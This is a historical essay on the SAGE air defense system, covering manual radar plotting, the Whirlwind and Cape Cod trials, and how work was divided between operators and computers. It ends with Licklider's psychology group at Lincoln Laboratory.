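# SAGE air defense and the division of work between operators and computers

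## Air defense by hand before the computer

SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was the computer-based air defense system of the United States and Canada, in service from 1958 to 1983. Its radar stations sent data over telephone lines to direction centers, each responsible for one sector of airspace. In each center, more than a hundred operators worked with an AN/FSQ-7, a vacuum-tube computer that IBM built in pairs so that one could stand by while the other ran. The computer tracked aircraft and calculated how fighters could reach them, while the operators made the decisions it could not, such as whether an aircraft was hostile and how to respond. *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, Volmar's (2019) history of the program, reports that the Air Force planned 46 direction centers in 1955 and finished 22.

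The "semi" in Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) refers to the people in the system. Before SAGE, airmen with headsets and grease pencils had spent years doing all the work themselves, from watching the radar screen to talking a fighter pilot toward a bomber. The engineers who introduced the computer had to fit it to existing radar stations and to crews with established habits. They divided the airmen's existing jobs between the operators and the machine.

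### From echo to track

A radar transmits short pulses of radio energy and picks up their echoes. The echo from an aircraft is called a radar return. The pulse travels at the speed of light, *c*, so the time *t* between pulse and echo gives the distance as *ct*/2, halved because the pulse goes out and back. An echo that arrives a thousandth of a second after the pulse comes from something about 81 nautical miles away. The antenna's direction at that moment gives the bearing. The return appears as a spot of light, or blip, on the operator's round screen, called the scope.

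A single blip was weak evidence of an aircraft, because hills, rain and stray reflections also made blips. A typical search radar of the period turned four times a minute, so the scope reader got a new reading every 15 seconds, during which an aircraft flying at 480 knots moved two nautical miles. A row of blips about that far apart, along a line that an aircraft might fly, was decent evidence of an aircraft. Once the crew accepted it as one, they opened a track, the running record of one aircraft's position and velocity. In 1950 they kept this record as a line of pencil marks on a sheet of plastic, a job the computer would take over in SAGE. Measuring altitude required a separate radar, the height finder, which some stations didn't have.

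The crew could not tell from a plain radar return whose aircraft it was. To identify a track, they compared it with filed flight plans or called the pilot by radio. Some military aircraft carried a transponder, a device that responds to radar with an identifying signal, but many did not, and many airliners and private planes also flew over the United States.

### Telling and plotting

The Air Force already called the operations room at a main radar station a direction center. Volmar describes the direction center of about 1950 as a small, dark, noisy and sometimes sweltering hut. A scope reader called out the grid position of a blip over the intercom. Plotters stood behind a large plexiglass map and marked each position in grease pencil, writing their symbols backward so that the officers in front could read them. A panel on the left listed the active tracks, and one on the right showed the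 fighters' status.

An airman called a teller then read the track over the telephone to the control center, which supervised several direction centers and had no radar of its own. The Air Force called this forward-telling. At the control center, another plotter, listening on a headset, pushed a wooden block across a map table while the commander's staff watched from raised platforms. When an aircraft neared the edge of a sector, the teller also had to pass the track to the neighboring station, which was called cross-telling. Four people handled each observation on its way to the control center, or six if it began at an outlying early-warning radar.

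At the control center, a section with liaison officers from the civil aviation authority and the other services tried to identify each track. If it could not identify one, the duty controller could order fighters into the air. Once the fighters had climbed, he handed them to a controller at a direction center, who steered them by voice. This controller estimated where the fighters' path would cross the unidentified aircraft's, often with a circular slide rule made for the purpose, and gave the pilot a heading. He then watched both blips and corrected the heading as they moved.

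Ground controllers had to direct pilots who were strangers to them, and the work was delicate. After an exercise in June 1950, the commander of one fighter group complained that one controller sounded panicked in every transmission and that another, on hearing that a pilot was low on fuel, tried to send him farther from his base. The radar squadron replied that the pilots did not understand ground control and were unfriendly about it.

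Every step in the chain also took time. An aircraft at 480 knots covers 8 nautical miles a minute. If four people each need 15 seconds to hear a position, mark it and pass it on, the block on the control center's table is one minute, or 8 miles, behind the aircraft. With six people it is 12 miles behind. A steady lag would do limited harm, because a controller could correct for it by moving the plot forward along its course. But the crews did not know the lag. If a mark could be one to three minutes old, the bomber could be anywhere along a 16-mile stretch, or off that line if it had turned.

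Controllers' distrust of tracks passed from other stations was perhaps a worse problem than the errors in position. One station could follow a jet for half an hour at most, so an interception usually depended on reports from a neighboring station. Air Force analysts who studied the June 1950 exercise found that tellers often passed a track to the neighboring station too late, or to the wrong one, or not at all. Controllers knew this and tended to wait until the intruder appeared on their own scope, when it was often too late for their fighters to take off and climb to meet it.

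### Saturation

The crew has to talk about and mark each aircraft on the board every minute. If a plotter needs ten seconds to make a mark and each track needs a new mark every minute, that plotter can keep six tracks current. With a seventh, a track goes out of date or drops off the board. Saturation is the point at which more aircraft arrive than the plotters and tellers can handle. Adding plotters helps until they get in each other's way at the same sheet of plexiglass.

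Better radar made manual plotting easier to overload. In 1943 a prototype microwave radar near Tampa, Florida, detected so much that on some days it could have reported 12,000 plots, about eight a minute around the clock. The regional filter center, where staff sorted reports arriving by telephone, could not have handled that many. The radar's engineers and the Army Air Forces had to set up a second plotting room beside the radar to reduce the number of reports sent to the center.

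Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an Air Force research contractor, concluded from the exercises of the time that an overloaded crew handled markedly fewer aircraft than it had just before the overload. RAND later built a mock direction center to study the effect.

The Air Force ran four exercises between June 1949 and June 1950, the first large trials of the postwar network. The clearest figures come from the two in the Pacific Northwest. In DRUMMERBOY, in November 1949, Strategic Air Command bombers flew mock raids on targets that included the Hanford plutonium works, the dams on the Columbia River and the Boeing plant in Seattle. Fighters intercepted 18 percent of the attacks before the bombers could release their bombs. In WHIPSTOCK, the following June, they intercepted 33 percent.

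Those percentages reflect more than saturation. In WHIPSTOCK the radars never detected half the raids on Hanford, and faster plotting would not have helped against those. Bad weather hampered both exercises because the newest fighter, the F-86, lacked the electronics to find bombers in cloud or darkness. The daily records from DRUMMERBOY were too patchy for statistical analysis. The better evidence of saturation is the report on WHIPSTOCK by the 25th Air Division, which ran the defense. Its officers admitted that the picture on the control center's board had been below standard. They blamed scope readers, plotters and tellers who could not keep up with the traffic, and a plotting board that could not hold it all. They said the delays kept the commander from shifting his fighters in time.

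An interception rate of one in three was respectable by the standards of the previous war. *The Birth of SAGE*, McMullen's official Air Force history, records that General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, told Congress in 1953 that stopping a quarter of the attackers would be highly capable defense. Vandenberg recalled a wartime commander's view that steady losses of 4 percent would have ruined the morale of his bomber crews, who had to come back night after night. But in March 1950 Vandenberg's own staff had warned that 50 atomic bombs on target might leave the country unable to mobilize. If defenders stop a third of the bombers and each carries one bomb, an enemy needs only 75 aircraft to deliver 50 bombs in a single raid.

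Officers discussed some remedies that needed no new machinery, including moving decisions closer to the radar. In DRUMMERBOY only the duty controller at the control center could send up fighters, though earlier exercises had let direction centers do so to save time. WHIPSTOCK gave the direction centers part of the identification work. The change seemed sound to the division's officers, but they still wanted someone at the control center who had all the information and could overrule the stations.

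Officers mostly blamed the lowest-ranking personnel. The analysts of WHIPSTOCK complained of "overdependence on the human element" and called the plotter one of the slowest and weakest parts of the system. The work was monotonous, and the men who did it were very young. Across the Air Force, 77 percent of privates and corporals were under 22. Most of those whose terms ended in 1949 left the service, which lost the benefit of their training. Volmar sees considerable class prejudice, and some prejudice about race and sex, in the officers' talk of the human element, but also grants that no amount of training would have removed the limits of human attention.

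Colonel Clinton Vincent, who commanded the 25th Air Division, asked for a crash project to send and display radar data automatically. Half a year earlier, his superior, General Hugo Rush, had written that air defense needed automation no more than any other military operation, and that only individual pieces of technical equipment should become automatic. One month after WHIPSTOCK, the Continental Air Command formally requested "a partially automatic information handling system," in which officers would still command, but with fewer enlisted men between them and the radar.

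### Valley's committee

By then a group of scientists was already working on the same problem. The Soviet Union had exploded its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, about three years before American intelligence expected it. George Valley, an associate professor of physics at MIT, was a member of the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board. According to the history published by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which was founded as a result of these events, he arranged to visit a radar station and was appalled. The equipment was left over from the war, and the operators had little training. The station relied on high-frequency radio, which depends on a layer of the upper atmosphere that a nuclear explosion would disturb. On November 8 Valley wrote to the board's chairman about his concerns. By mid-December the Air Force had made him head of the eight-member Air Defense Systems Engineering Committee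 (ADSEC), which met weekly from January 20, 1950.

The committee worried most about low-flying bombers. A Soviet aircraft could cross the Arctic at high altitude and then drop beneath the radar beams for the last tenth of the journey, losing little range. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the earth curves away, so a radar near the ground can detect an aircraft at *h* feet out to about 1.23√*h* nautical miles. That is 213 miles for an aircraft at 30,000 feet and 27 miles for one at 500 feet. Because the area covered grows with the square of the distance, covering the same country at 500 feet takes some sixty times as many stations as at 30,000 feet.

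ADSEC therefore wanted many radars, close together. This would have overwhelmed a manual system, because each new station added scope readers, tellers and borders across which crews had to pass tracks. The crews in the Northwest were close to overload with only a few stations. Closing the gap at low altitude meant removing the voice relay. According to a summary by MITRE, a research corporation that later worked on SAGE, the committee recommended automatic transmission of radar data and a central computer to improve tracking and the control of weapons.

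That computer would have to work in real time, taking in data while events were happening and processing it before the events had moved on. If the radar turned every 15 seconds, the computer had to deal with one sweep's returns before the next sweep brought more. An answer two minutes late would put an aircraft 16 miles from its true position. Most calculating machines of 1950 worked on a problem for as long as necessary and then printed an answer, and an hour's delay did no harm. The phrase "real time" became common only in the 1960s. When Valley telephoned computer manufacturers about the idea, they took him for a crackpot. He found a suitable machine, the unfinished Whirlwind, on his own campus.

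The committee seems to have thought that turning the radar's continuous signal into digits was a harder problem than computing, which only required waiting for machines with enough capacity. The historian Edwards (2014) was struck by this ranking in *ADSEC Final Report, 1950*, a note he sent to colleagues with the newly declassified document.

How much of this was new is open to dispute. Lincoln Laboratory's history starts with one alarmed professor, Valley, but Volmar finds that the ideas were already in circulation well before that. Air Force engineers in New Jersey had sketched an automated "air defense central" by early 1946, and others in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a tentative scheme for sending radar data in digital code by April 1947. Valley and two colleagues had also signed a report in 1946 in which they blamed the relaying of positions by voice for delays and errors that made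 reliable control impossible. On this evidence, ADSEC brought existing ideas together around one kind of machine rather than inventing automated air defense. The chief of staff was also willing to listen to it, shortly before the Korean War made money plentiful.

The committee's final report, signed on October 24, 1950, contains the earliest plan in this history for dividing the work of air defense between people and machines. The committee compared air defense to an organism with senses, nerves, a means of analyzing data, a center of judgement and limbs. One of its examples was Julius Caesar's army, in which scouts saw, runners carried the news, the staff filtered out the nonsense, and Caesar decided. The committee called the existing American organism "lame, purblind, and idiot-like" and proposed to mechanize nearly all of it, but not judgement, which meant deciding whether to attack an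 aircraft, which base to send fighters from, and how many to send. It thought a machine might someday make even these decisions, along the lines of the chess-playing program that the mathematician Claude Shannon had recently described, but wrote that men would make them at first and "possibly always."

### The Fitts list

Psychologists were also working on function allocation, which means deciding which tasks in a system go to people and which to machines. In *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*, a memoir of the field's early years, Roscoe (1997) puts it first among an engineering psychologist's concerns. He describes starting from what the system must deliver and working backward to the functions that this requires. The psychologist then asks whether a person or a machine would perform each function more reliably and cheaply.

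Paul Fitts led the Army Air Forces' psychology group at Wright Field in Ohio from 1945 and moved to Ohio State University in 1949. In 1951 he edited *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report for the National Research Council that contained what is now known as the Fitts list.

Fitts and his colleagues judged that people surpassed the machines of the day at:

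- detecting small amounts of light or sound
- perceiving patterns of light or sound
- improvising and using flexible procedures
- storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts at the right time
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgement

They judged that machines surpassed people at:

- responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely
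- performing repetitive, routine tasks
- storing information briefly and then erasing it completely
- reasoning deductively, including computation
- doing many different things at once

Fitts's list clearly divides the jobs in a 1950 direction center between people and machines. People would pick faint blips out of clutter and decide whether to attack. Machines would take over the plotter's job of marking positions on plexiglass and wiping them off, which closely matches the list's item on storing information briefly and then erasing it completely. ADSEC had drawn much the same line, but it signed its report in 1950, before Fitts's came out, so it cannot have taken the line from the published list. The resemblance doesn't show whether the engineers who later designed SAGE used the list, since anyone who had watched a saturated plotting room might have reached the same division unaided.

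The actual jobs were also less clear-cut than the list. Volmar points out that in the Battle of Britain, people in the reporting chain constantly adjusted how much they passed on, and how fast, according to the pressure of the moment and how far they trusted the information. A teller who holds back a routine track to get an urgent one through is exercising judgement as well as doing clerical work. Anyone mechanizing the teller's job would have to decide who or what should exercise that judgement.

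## Whirlwind and the Cape Cod tests, 1950 to 1955

Engineers at MIT worked out which jobs to leave to people by connecting the Whirlwind computer to a radar, sending aircraft past the radar and seeing what the program got wrong. The Navy had ordered Whirlwind in 1944 as the control system for a flight trainer, but by 1946 Jay Forrester, the engineer in charge, had decided to build a general-purpose digital computer instead. A trainer has to respond while the pilot is still moving the controls, so Forrester's group designed for speed and reliability. They made each number only 16 binary digits long. Jacobs (1986) explains in his memoir of the project, *The SAGE Air Defense System*, that this was too short for most scientific calculation but long enough for control work. Sixteen digits divide a map 400 miles wide into steps of about 37 feet, much finer than the radar in the early tests, which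 measured distance only to the nearest mile or so.

Whirlwind's weak point was its memory, which in 1951 held 256 numbers or instructions on the faces of special cathode-ray tubes that often failed. When a fault came up, one engineer would go straight to a particular tube and tap it in a certain way. The first program that both tracked aircraft and directed a fighter had to fit in this memory.

### A fighter guided over a telephone line

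The radar was a wartime microwave set at Bedford, outside Boston. Sending its whole picture to Whirlwind in Cambridge would have required a microwave link, so engineers at the Air Force's Cambridge research center built a digital radar relay that sent much less data. As the beam swept across a spot, the relay added up the echoes from successive pulses. If the sum passed a set threshold, the relay treated the spot as a target and sent its range and bearing in binary digits over an ordinary telephone line, at 1,300 bits a second. The relay thus picked out targets before the computer received any data, a job that scope readers did by eye in manual direction centers.

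Whirlwind began receiving radar data in September 1950, and in April 1951 it guided a live interception for the first time. For an interception, the program followed both aircraft and calculated a collision course, the heading on which the fighter would meet the target if neither changed speed or direction. The two aircraft must move equally fast across the line between them, which gives

*v*_f sin λ = *v*_t sin θ

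where *v*_f and *v*_t are the speeds of the fighter and the target, and λ and θ are the angles their paths make with that line. If a 300-knot bomber crosses at a right angle, a 400-knot fighter has to aim about 49 degrees ahead of it. The computer displayed the heading as a number, and a person read it to the pilot over the radio.

Volmar writes that, because of equipment trouble and bad weather, these early experiments proved little more than that radar signals could enter a computer as data. The April interception achieved more, but it involved only one fighter and one cooperative target, far less than air defense would require.

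### Following an aircraft

The collision course is only as good as the program's estimate of the target's speed. If the program takes that 300-knot bomber to be flying at 330 knots, it sends the fighter off seven degrees wrong. A radar measures position, not speed, and its positions are rough, so the quality of the whole system depended on how the program turned a string of rough positions into a track. Wieser (1953), in *Cape Cod System and Demonstration*, a talk he gave while leading the system's design, set out the procedure. On each scan, or turn of the antenna, the program did the following:

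1. It converted the range and bearing of each return into *x* and *y* coordinates on a common map.
2. It compared the return with the positions it had predicted for existing tracks. If the return fell inside a search area around one of those predictions, the program assigned it to that track. This is correlation.
3. It used the return to correct the track's position and velocity, a step the engineers called smoothing.
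4. It predicted where the aircraft would be at the next scan. If no return came, it carried the track forward on the prediction alone, as a navigator does by dead reckoning.

A simple form of the correction uses two constants. Let *T* be the time between scans and *e* the distance by which the return differs from the prediction. Then

new position = predicted position + *a* × *e*

new velocity = old velocity + *b* × *e* / *T*

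An aircraft flying at 480 knots should move 1.6 nautical miles between scans of a radar that turns once every 12 seconds. If the return shows that it has moved 2.0, *e* is 0.4. With illustrative constants of one half for *a* and one quarter for *b*, the new position is 1.6 + 0.2 = 1.8 miles. An extra 0.4 miles in 12 seconds is 120 knots, and a quarter of that is 30, so the new velocity is 510 knots. The program then predicts that the aircraft will be at 3.5 miles on the next scan.

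The program cannot yet distinguish a misplaced radar return from a real increase in speed. If the aircraft stayed at 480 knots, the next return appears at 3.2 miles and the estimate falls back to about 488 knots. If it accelerated to 600 knots, the next return appears at 4.0 miles and the estimate rises only to about 548 knots. Larger constants would catch the acceleration sooner, but they would also make the track jump at every bad measurement.

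MIT's programmers tried several smoothing methods on live data. By April 1952 they had stopped experimenting and preferred one labelled NLS-2C, according to *Group 61 Bi-Weekly* (1952), a progress report from the team that wrote the air defense programs. "NLS" apparently stood for non-linear smoothing, in which the fraction of an error that the program corrects depends on the error's size.

The search area involved a similar compromise. An aircraft that turned sharply could leave a small area, but a large area took in clutter and other aircraft. The problem was worst during an interception, when two aircraft were deliberately brought together. A program described in MIT Digital Computer Laboratory's *Group 61 Bi-Weekly Report* (1952) for September 12 limited the search area to a mile and a half once the fighter and target were within eight miles of each other. MIT Digital Computer Laboratory's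 *Group 61 Biweekly Report* (1952) for December 19 lists the methods programmers were still comparing for tracks that crossed: give each return to the track it fitted best, average all the returns in the area, or average those close to the predicted position and choose the best fit farther out.

Command tracking avoided part of the problem for friendly fighters. The computer had issued each fighter's heading, so it could calculate the fighter's velocity from that heading and the known airspeed instead of inferring it from the radar returns.

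### Starting a track

Once a track exists, the program has to search only a small area around the aircraft's predicted position. Before that, it has no prediction, so any radar return that doesn't match an existing track could be a new aircraft, wherever it is on the map. In early 1953 the program stored these unmatched returns and started a track when it received two that were consistent with each other within five consecutive scans. Wieser called this criterion arbitrary.

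Some illustrative numbers show how hard it was to choose a better one. Suppose that clutter produces a return in a certain patch of the map on one scan in ten, at random. The chance of at least two returns in five scans is

1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.08

A map with 1,000 such patches would then yield about 80 false tracks in five scans. Waiting for three returns reduces that number to about nine, but it also reduces the chance that an aircraft the radar detects on half its scans will qualify as a track, from 81 percent to 50 percent. Real clutter is even harder to filter out, because a hill or a storm returns echoes from the same place scan after scan.

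False tracks also used up memory. In December 1952 one programmer warned that if a radar sent more than three times its usual amount of data, automatic initiation would fill the storage. He proposed throwing away all of that radar's data for the scan, or at least not starting any tracks from it.

Automatic initiation did work where a person had first narrowed the search. In January 1953 the team tried to have Whirlwind pick up a fighter as it took off from Grenier Field in New Hampshire. Someone at the airfield would report the take-off, and the program would search near the field. The MIT Digital Computer Laboratory's *Air Defense Biweekly* (1953) for January 30 records that the first attempt failed, partly because the program started tracking the observers' aircraft instead. A week later the team replaced that aircraft with a direct telephone line, and the program picked up the fighter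 on both take-offs.

Everywhere else, an operator could start the track with a light gun. Robert Everett, who had done Whirlwind's logical design, held the patent on the gun. It was a photocell that the operator placed over a spot on the screen before pressing a trigger. Whirlwind drew the spots one after another, too quickly for the eye to separate them. When it drew the spot under the gun, the photocell detected the flash and sent a pulse back to the computer. The program identified the spot from the timing of the pulse. The operator used a selector switch to choose what the program did next, for example start tracking the aircraft or treat it as an interceptor.

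This let the operator use information that the two-in-five rule did not take into account, such as a line of blips over many scans or a patch that was always full of echoes. One programmer proposed replaying the last three to six scans of a small area in quick succession to make them easier to compare. The operator could then point at an old return, and the program would correlate it with all the returns since. The gun was no help with an aircraft that the relay had failed to send, because there was nothing on the screen to point at.

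A person also had to step in when the program was losing a track. J. Levenson, who was writing the display for this job in January 1953, found that the computer usually could not detect trouble early enough for someone to think about it and reply. He therefore had the program act at once and alert the operator, called the track monitor, who could reverse the action if it was wrong. If two tracks had exchanged identities as they crossed, the monitor changed the number with the light gun. A monitor who saw an aircraft heading into clutter could also tell the program to ignore returns for a set number of scans.

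In Levenson's arrangement, the same decision belonged to the computer at first and to the monitor a few seconds later, so the work was not divided simply by what people and machines do best. Wieser put the general policy more simply in his talk that March, saying that people "make decisions and improvise while the computer handles the routine tasks." TM-20, Lincoln Laboratory's proposal to the Air Force that January, also assigned comparison and correlation to the machine and complex patterns to people. It gave people some other jobs as well, not because of human talent but because those jobs came up too rarely to be worth automating.

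### Good days and bad days

On September 10, 1952, the team demonstrated the system to the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, and it went badly. Clouds from a passing storm front filled the screen with echoes, and the aircraft had to fly so high that they were partly above the radar beam. One demonstration used recorded data, and someone started the wrong recording. An abnormal display spoiled the last run, and the next day the engineers traced it to a loose cable in the computer. In his summary, Wieser blamed the weather, marginal radar data, one computer error and one operator error. Several interceptions succeeded that afternoon, but only between the demonstrations.

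From September 8 to 10, the team logged 18 attempted interceptions with propeller aircraft. In seven, the fighter passed within 2,000 feet of the target, and the best runs came within about 300 feet. Another five ended one or two miles off. The remaining six produced no interception. Two of these stopped on a parity alarm, the computer's signal that it had garbled a number. One failed for lack of usable radar data, and three failed because someone had entered the wrong airspeed for the fighter. Automating the plotter's work had left a new clerical job, and errors in it could ruin an interception just as plotting errors could.

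Between mid-August and the end of November 1952, the team scheduled 321 hours of flying and cancelled 188 of them, or 59 percent. In December the team tried interceptions that ended with a turn onto the target. The first run went fairly well, but in the next two the program behaved erratically just as the fighter needed its turn instructions. The programmers suspected either faulty radar data or a correlation fault that gave the track an absurdly high speed.

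MIT Digital Computer Laboratory's *Air Defense Biweekly Report* (1953) for January 16 announced that Lincoln Laboratory would demonstrate a whole air defense system to the Air Force by September. The division of work was not yet settled, and the *Air Defense Biweekly Report* (1953) for February 13 recorded changes to the titles and exact duties of some operators. In March the team could show visitors the system tracking up to 16 aircraft at once. Operators started the tracks in one part of the area, and the program started them in the other. In May the team carried out two interceptions at the same time, but an attempt at four failed. The *Air Defense Biweekly Report* (1953) for May 8 attributed the failure to several kinds of equipment trouble.

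### The Cape Cod system

The Cape Cod System, which went into full operation in September 1953, was named for the location of its main radar, at Truro near the tip of the cape. Smaller radars around New England covered the gaps at low altitude. All the radars sent data to a direction center in Cambridge, where Whirlwind converted every return to the same coordinates, so that two radars detecting one aircraft could contribute to one track. The center had about 30 operator positions, which were early versions of the consoles SAGE would use.

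The program needed about 20,000 instructions, and Whirlwind's fast memory could hold about a tenth of that. The computer kept the rest on a magnetic drum and loaded each part when needed. A month before the system opened, Forrester's group had replaced the memory tubes with magnetic cores, small ceramic rings that each stored one binary digit. Jacobs reports that the average time between memory failures rose from two hours to two weeks, an improvement that most of the operators' jobs depended on.

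People also did some of the filtering. A screen with a photocell facing it stood between each radar and the computer. A person identified where hills and other fixed objects appeared on the screen and covered those places with opaque material, so the photocell could not pick them up and send them to the computer. The method was inexpensive and effective, but it also hid any aircraft that passed behind the mask.

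By December 1953 the system had tracked 48 aircraft at once, three times as many as in March. Strategic Air Command bombers flew against it as the enemy. The tests and the later trials that grew out of them totaled about 5,000 sorties. A Bell Telephone Laboratories review that December was partly unfavorable. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Comments on BTL Report #3 to ARDC* (1954) conceded that the plan was weak in detecting aircraft and that the laboratory needed more test results from Cape Cod, but rejected Bell's third main criticism as a misunderstanding.

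An improved version ran in the winter of 1954–55. The frankest account of both versions comes from two of the people responsible for them. Boehmer and Wieser (1955), in *Test Program for 1954 Cape Cod System*, attributed most of the unsatisfactory interceptions, leaving aside aircraft failures and weather, to three causes:

- The radar data were inaccurate, and too many returns came from things other than aircraft.
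- The program and its monitors had trouble starting tracks and keeping them.
- The people directing interceptions performed questionably when they had too many to handle, though limitations of the F-89C fighters had prevented a proper test of this.

Automatic initiation had "worked poorly" in 1953 because it produced too many false tracks. The programmers had written better logic for the 1954 version, but by July 1955 nobody had tested it, and the team had just found errors in it. The part that was supposed to warn monitors when a formation split up also had errors. Boehmer and Wieser wrote that SAGE needed adequate automatic initiation.

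Five years of trials had shown where people were needed, but no one had measured how many were needed or how much the monitors helped. Boehmer and Wieser proposed to track single aircraft with no human intervention, with normal monitoring and with a monitor watching continuously. Further tests, with crossing tracks and heavy traffic, would show how many tracks one monitor could handle. The designers of the AN/FSQ-7 had already assumed a figure for this, and IBM had held a production contract for the machine since February 1954. Boehmer and Wieser warned that if the figure was too high, the engineers would have to correct the design or accept a system that handled fewer aircraft.

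### The rivals

Britain's Royal Navy divided the work differently in its Comprehensive Display System, which was first demonstrated in complete form in June 1950. An operator used a trackball or joystick to place a marker over a blip, and the system stored the position as a pair of voltages. The system then moved the marker automatically until the aircraft turned sharply or its blip merged with others, when the operator had to place it again. Volmar reports that one person could probably handle about ten tracks this way, far more than by voice. The stored tracks fed a shared display for the officers in command.

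The University of Michigan proposed to adapt the British design for the US Air Force. Its Air Defense Integrated System, or ADIS, would store up to 100 local tracks and 60 from elsewhere at each direction center. It would send tracks between centers automatically in digital form, replacing most of the voice relay. Michigan's engineers thought a digital computer too expensive and unreliable for service by 1955, and they argued that the human eye was better at telling an aircraft from noise. They were right about the eye, at least in 1953, when Whirlwind was filling its map with false tracks. A human operator could also skip an unimportant blip when the screen got busy, but relying on operators required a larger crew.

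Lincoln Laboratory estimated that one of its centers could handle 600 tracks. When the Air Defense Command asked in October 1952 to go ahead with ADIS, Forrester attacked the proposal within days. In *ACDS System Opinions* (1952) he complained that Michigan had done more to list the problems of air defense than to solve them, and saw "a tendency to promise anything the Air Force, as customer, would like." He predicted that ADIS would not be ready before 1958 and that his own system would meet the 1955 deadline, but the first SAGE center did not open until July 1958.

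In January 1953 James Killian, MIT's president, threatened to withdraw from the program and asked for an outside review of the two designs. Michigan was also having trouble finding a manufacturer. Western Electric, the company best suited to the work, returned the specifications without comment. On May 6 the Air Force told both universities that it was dropping ADIS. Jacobs gives much of the credit to Killian's tactics and to MIT's live demonstrations, since Michigan had nothing comparable to show. Volmar thinks MIT had virtually won in advance because of its prestige in the Pentagon.

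The timing supports Volmar. The Air Force chose MIT's design four months before the Cape Cod system was fully working and seven months before Bell finished the outside review. MIT was ahead in working equipment, which was a reasonable basis for preferring its design. But nobody had flown the same raid against both systems, so the choice did not show that automatic tracking worked better than an operator with a joystick. The British system, which used the joystick, later did well. It went to sea aboard the carrier *Victorious* in 1958, and in 1959 the US Navy sent 23 jets against the ship and counted 21 as intercepted. However, the carrier's version held only 48 tracks, and a sector of the United States might need several hundred.

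Canada's navy and Ferranti Canada developed a digital system at about the same time as MIT. Their DATAR (Digital Automated Tracking and Resolving), tested as a prototype in 1953, combined sensor data from a group of ships into one picture and sent it back to all of them. Its operators used a trackball. The Canadian engineers knew the British work, and they too had a shared air picture running while SAGE was still only a plan.

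The claim that SAGE came first needs narrowing. Jacobs calls it the first military program to use a large real-time digital computer in support of a major mission, which seems right for systems in service. Whirlwind's interception in April 1951 also came two years before the DATAR trials. But before Whirlwind guided its first fighter, the British had already built a shared electronic picture of the air, with operators pointing at blips to tell a machine which ones mattered.

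## Licklider and the psychologists at Lincoln Laboratory, 1951 to 1957

While Forrester's engineers were learning from flight tests which jobs to leave to people, a group of experimental psychologists elsewhere in Lincoln Laboratory was studying how people read displays. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist of hearing who later became famous for a 1960 paper on partnership between people and computers, helped to found the group. The evidence supports a smaller role in SAGE than popular accounts of his life often give him, as head of the human-factors team responsible for fitting the equipment to its operators.

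### Project Charles

During the Second World War Licklider worked at Harvard's Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory, where he measured how much distortion and noise could be added to speech before aircrews stopped understanding it. He then moved to MIT to start a psychology section in the hope that it would grow into a department. Robert Fano, an MIT engineer who knew him, dates the move to July 1950 in his memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, *Joseph Carl Robnett Licklider* (1998), and describes him as an associate professor of electrical engineering. The encyclopedia entry *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett* also gives 1950, but a shorter biography, *Joseph C. R. Licklider*, has him on the MIT faculty from 1949.

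MIT was then holding summer studies for the armed services, in which scientists from several fields worked intensively on one military problem. Licklider joined Project Hartwell, on undersea warfare and overseas transport, and loved it. He then joined Project Charles, which studied air defense and endorsed the Valley committee's plan for a central digital computer. He told the historians Aspray and Norberg, in *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (1988), that the project had needed "one psychologist and 20 physicists." The number of physicists may be approximate, but he was the only psychologist.

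Accounts of Licklider's life give different dates for Project Charles. Its three-volume final report is dated August 1951, which rules out the encyclopedia entry's date of 1952. Licklider remembered the project as lasting two summers and the time in between. He may have been combining it with a second air defense study that Lincoln Laboratory ran in the summer of 1952. In the interview, 37 years later, he said several times that he could not remember the timing or keep his projects apart.

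Lincoln Laboratory grew out of Project Charles in 1951. It began in an old temporary building on the MIT campus while a permanent site was under construction at Hanscom Field, outside Boston. MITRE (1972), in a history of its own origins, records that the new laboratory took in the Servomechanisms Laboratory group that had built Whirlwind. The group became Division 6, under Forrester. Licklider found himself "wrapped up in air defense" before he had started his psychology section.

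### A group of psychologists and engineers

Engineers were connecting radars to computers, but Licklider saw that the physicists had not settled how to show the results to people or how people would respond. He set up a group to work on what they called the presentation of information, together with Herbert Weiss, a young engineer who later became an authority on large antennas. About half the members were experimental psychologists and half were electrical engineers. The group was supposed to build display equipment and make it work well for the user.

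To find psychologists, Licklider toured ten or twelve universities. He wanted experimentalists, not clinicians, and he cared more about general ability than about what a candidate already knew. He gave candidates the Graduate Record Examination and the Miller Analogies Test, a test of verbal reasoning, if they had not already taken them. His rule was to hire anyone who scored 85 or better on the analogies test. Many were still writing their dissertations, so he promised them up to half their time for that work and predicted that they would lose interest in it within six months, which by his account they all did.

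The recruits Licklider named in 1988 were William McGill, later president of Columbia University; Herbert Jenkins, later a professor at McMaster University; William Harris, who was still at Lincoln Laboratory about 36 years after joining; and Joseph Bennett, who died young. George Miller, who had worked with him at Harvard on how people understand interrupted speech, also joined. Miller is best known for a 1956 paper on how few items people can hold in mind at once.

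Fano calls Licklider the leader of the psychology group and Miller its co-leader. According to the encyclopedia entry, Miller was the official leader and Licklider a consultant who worked closely with him. The two descriptions may fit different years. Licklider was there first and did much of the hiring. When Lincoln Laboratory moved to its permanent site a couple of years later, one of them had to go with it and the other had to stay on campus to build the psychology section. They flipped a coin, and Miller went while Licklider stayed, though both thought they had lost. Licklider was a consultant at the laboratory from 1952 to 1955 but acted as an unofficial leader of the group.

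Fano's memoir draws on the 1988 interview for the coin toss and several other points, so it is not fully independent evidence on this. In the interview, Licklider says that he and Weiss created the group, but he doesn't say that he headed human factors for SAGE.

The group also lost McGill and Jenkins when Licklider brought them back from Lincoln to the campus to teach in his section, which had five doctoral students and plenty of money from research contracts. The section had begun to award doctorates before anyone told the MIT faculty that it was becoming a department. The dean was appalled when he found out, but the senior psychologists whom MIT then consulted thought the section was a good nucleus for a real department.

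### What the psychologists studied

Air defense gave experimental psychologists plenty of work because people had to read the tracks on the screens and direct the fighters. They had to read the screens quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator is looking for one symbol among 60 and can check four a second. On average the search takes 30 or 31 checks, or about 7.6 seconds, during which an aircraft at 480 knots flies about one nautical mile. If the display marks the 15 possible symbols, the average search falls to two seconds. Measuring effects like this takes careful experiments on people, which radar engineers were not trained to run.

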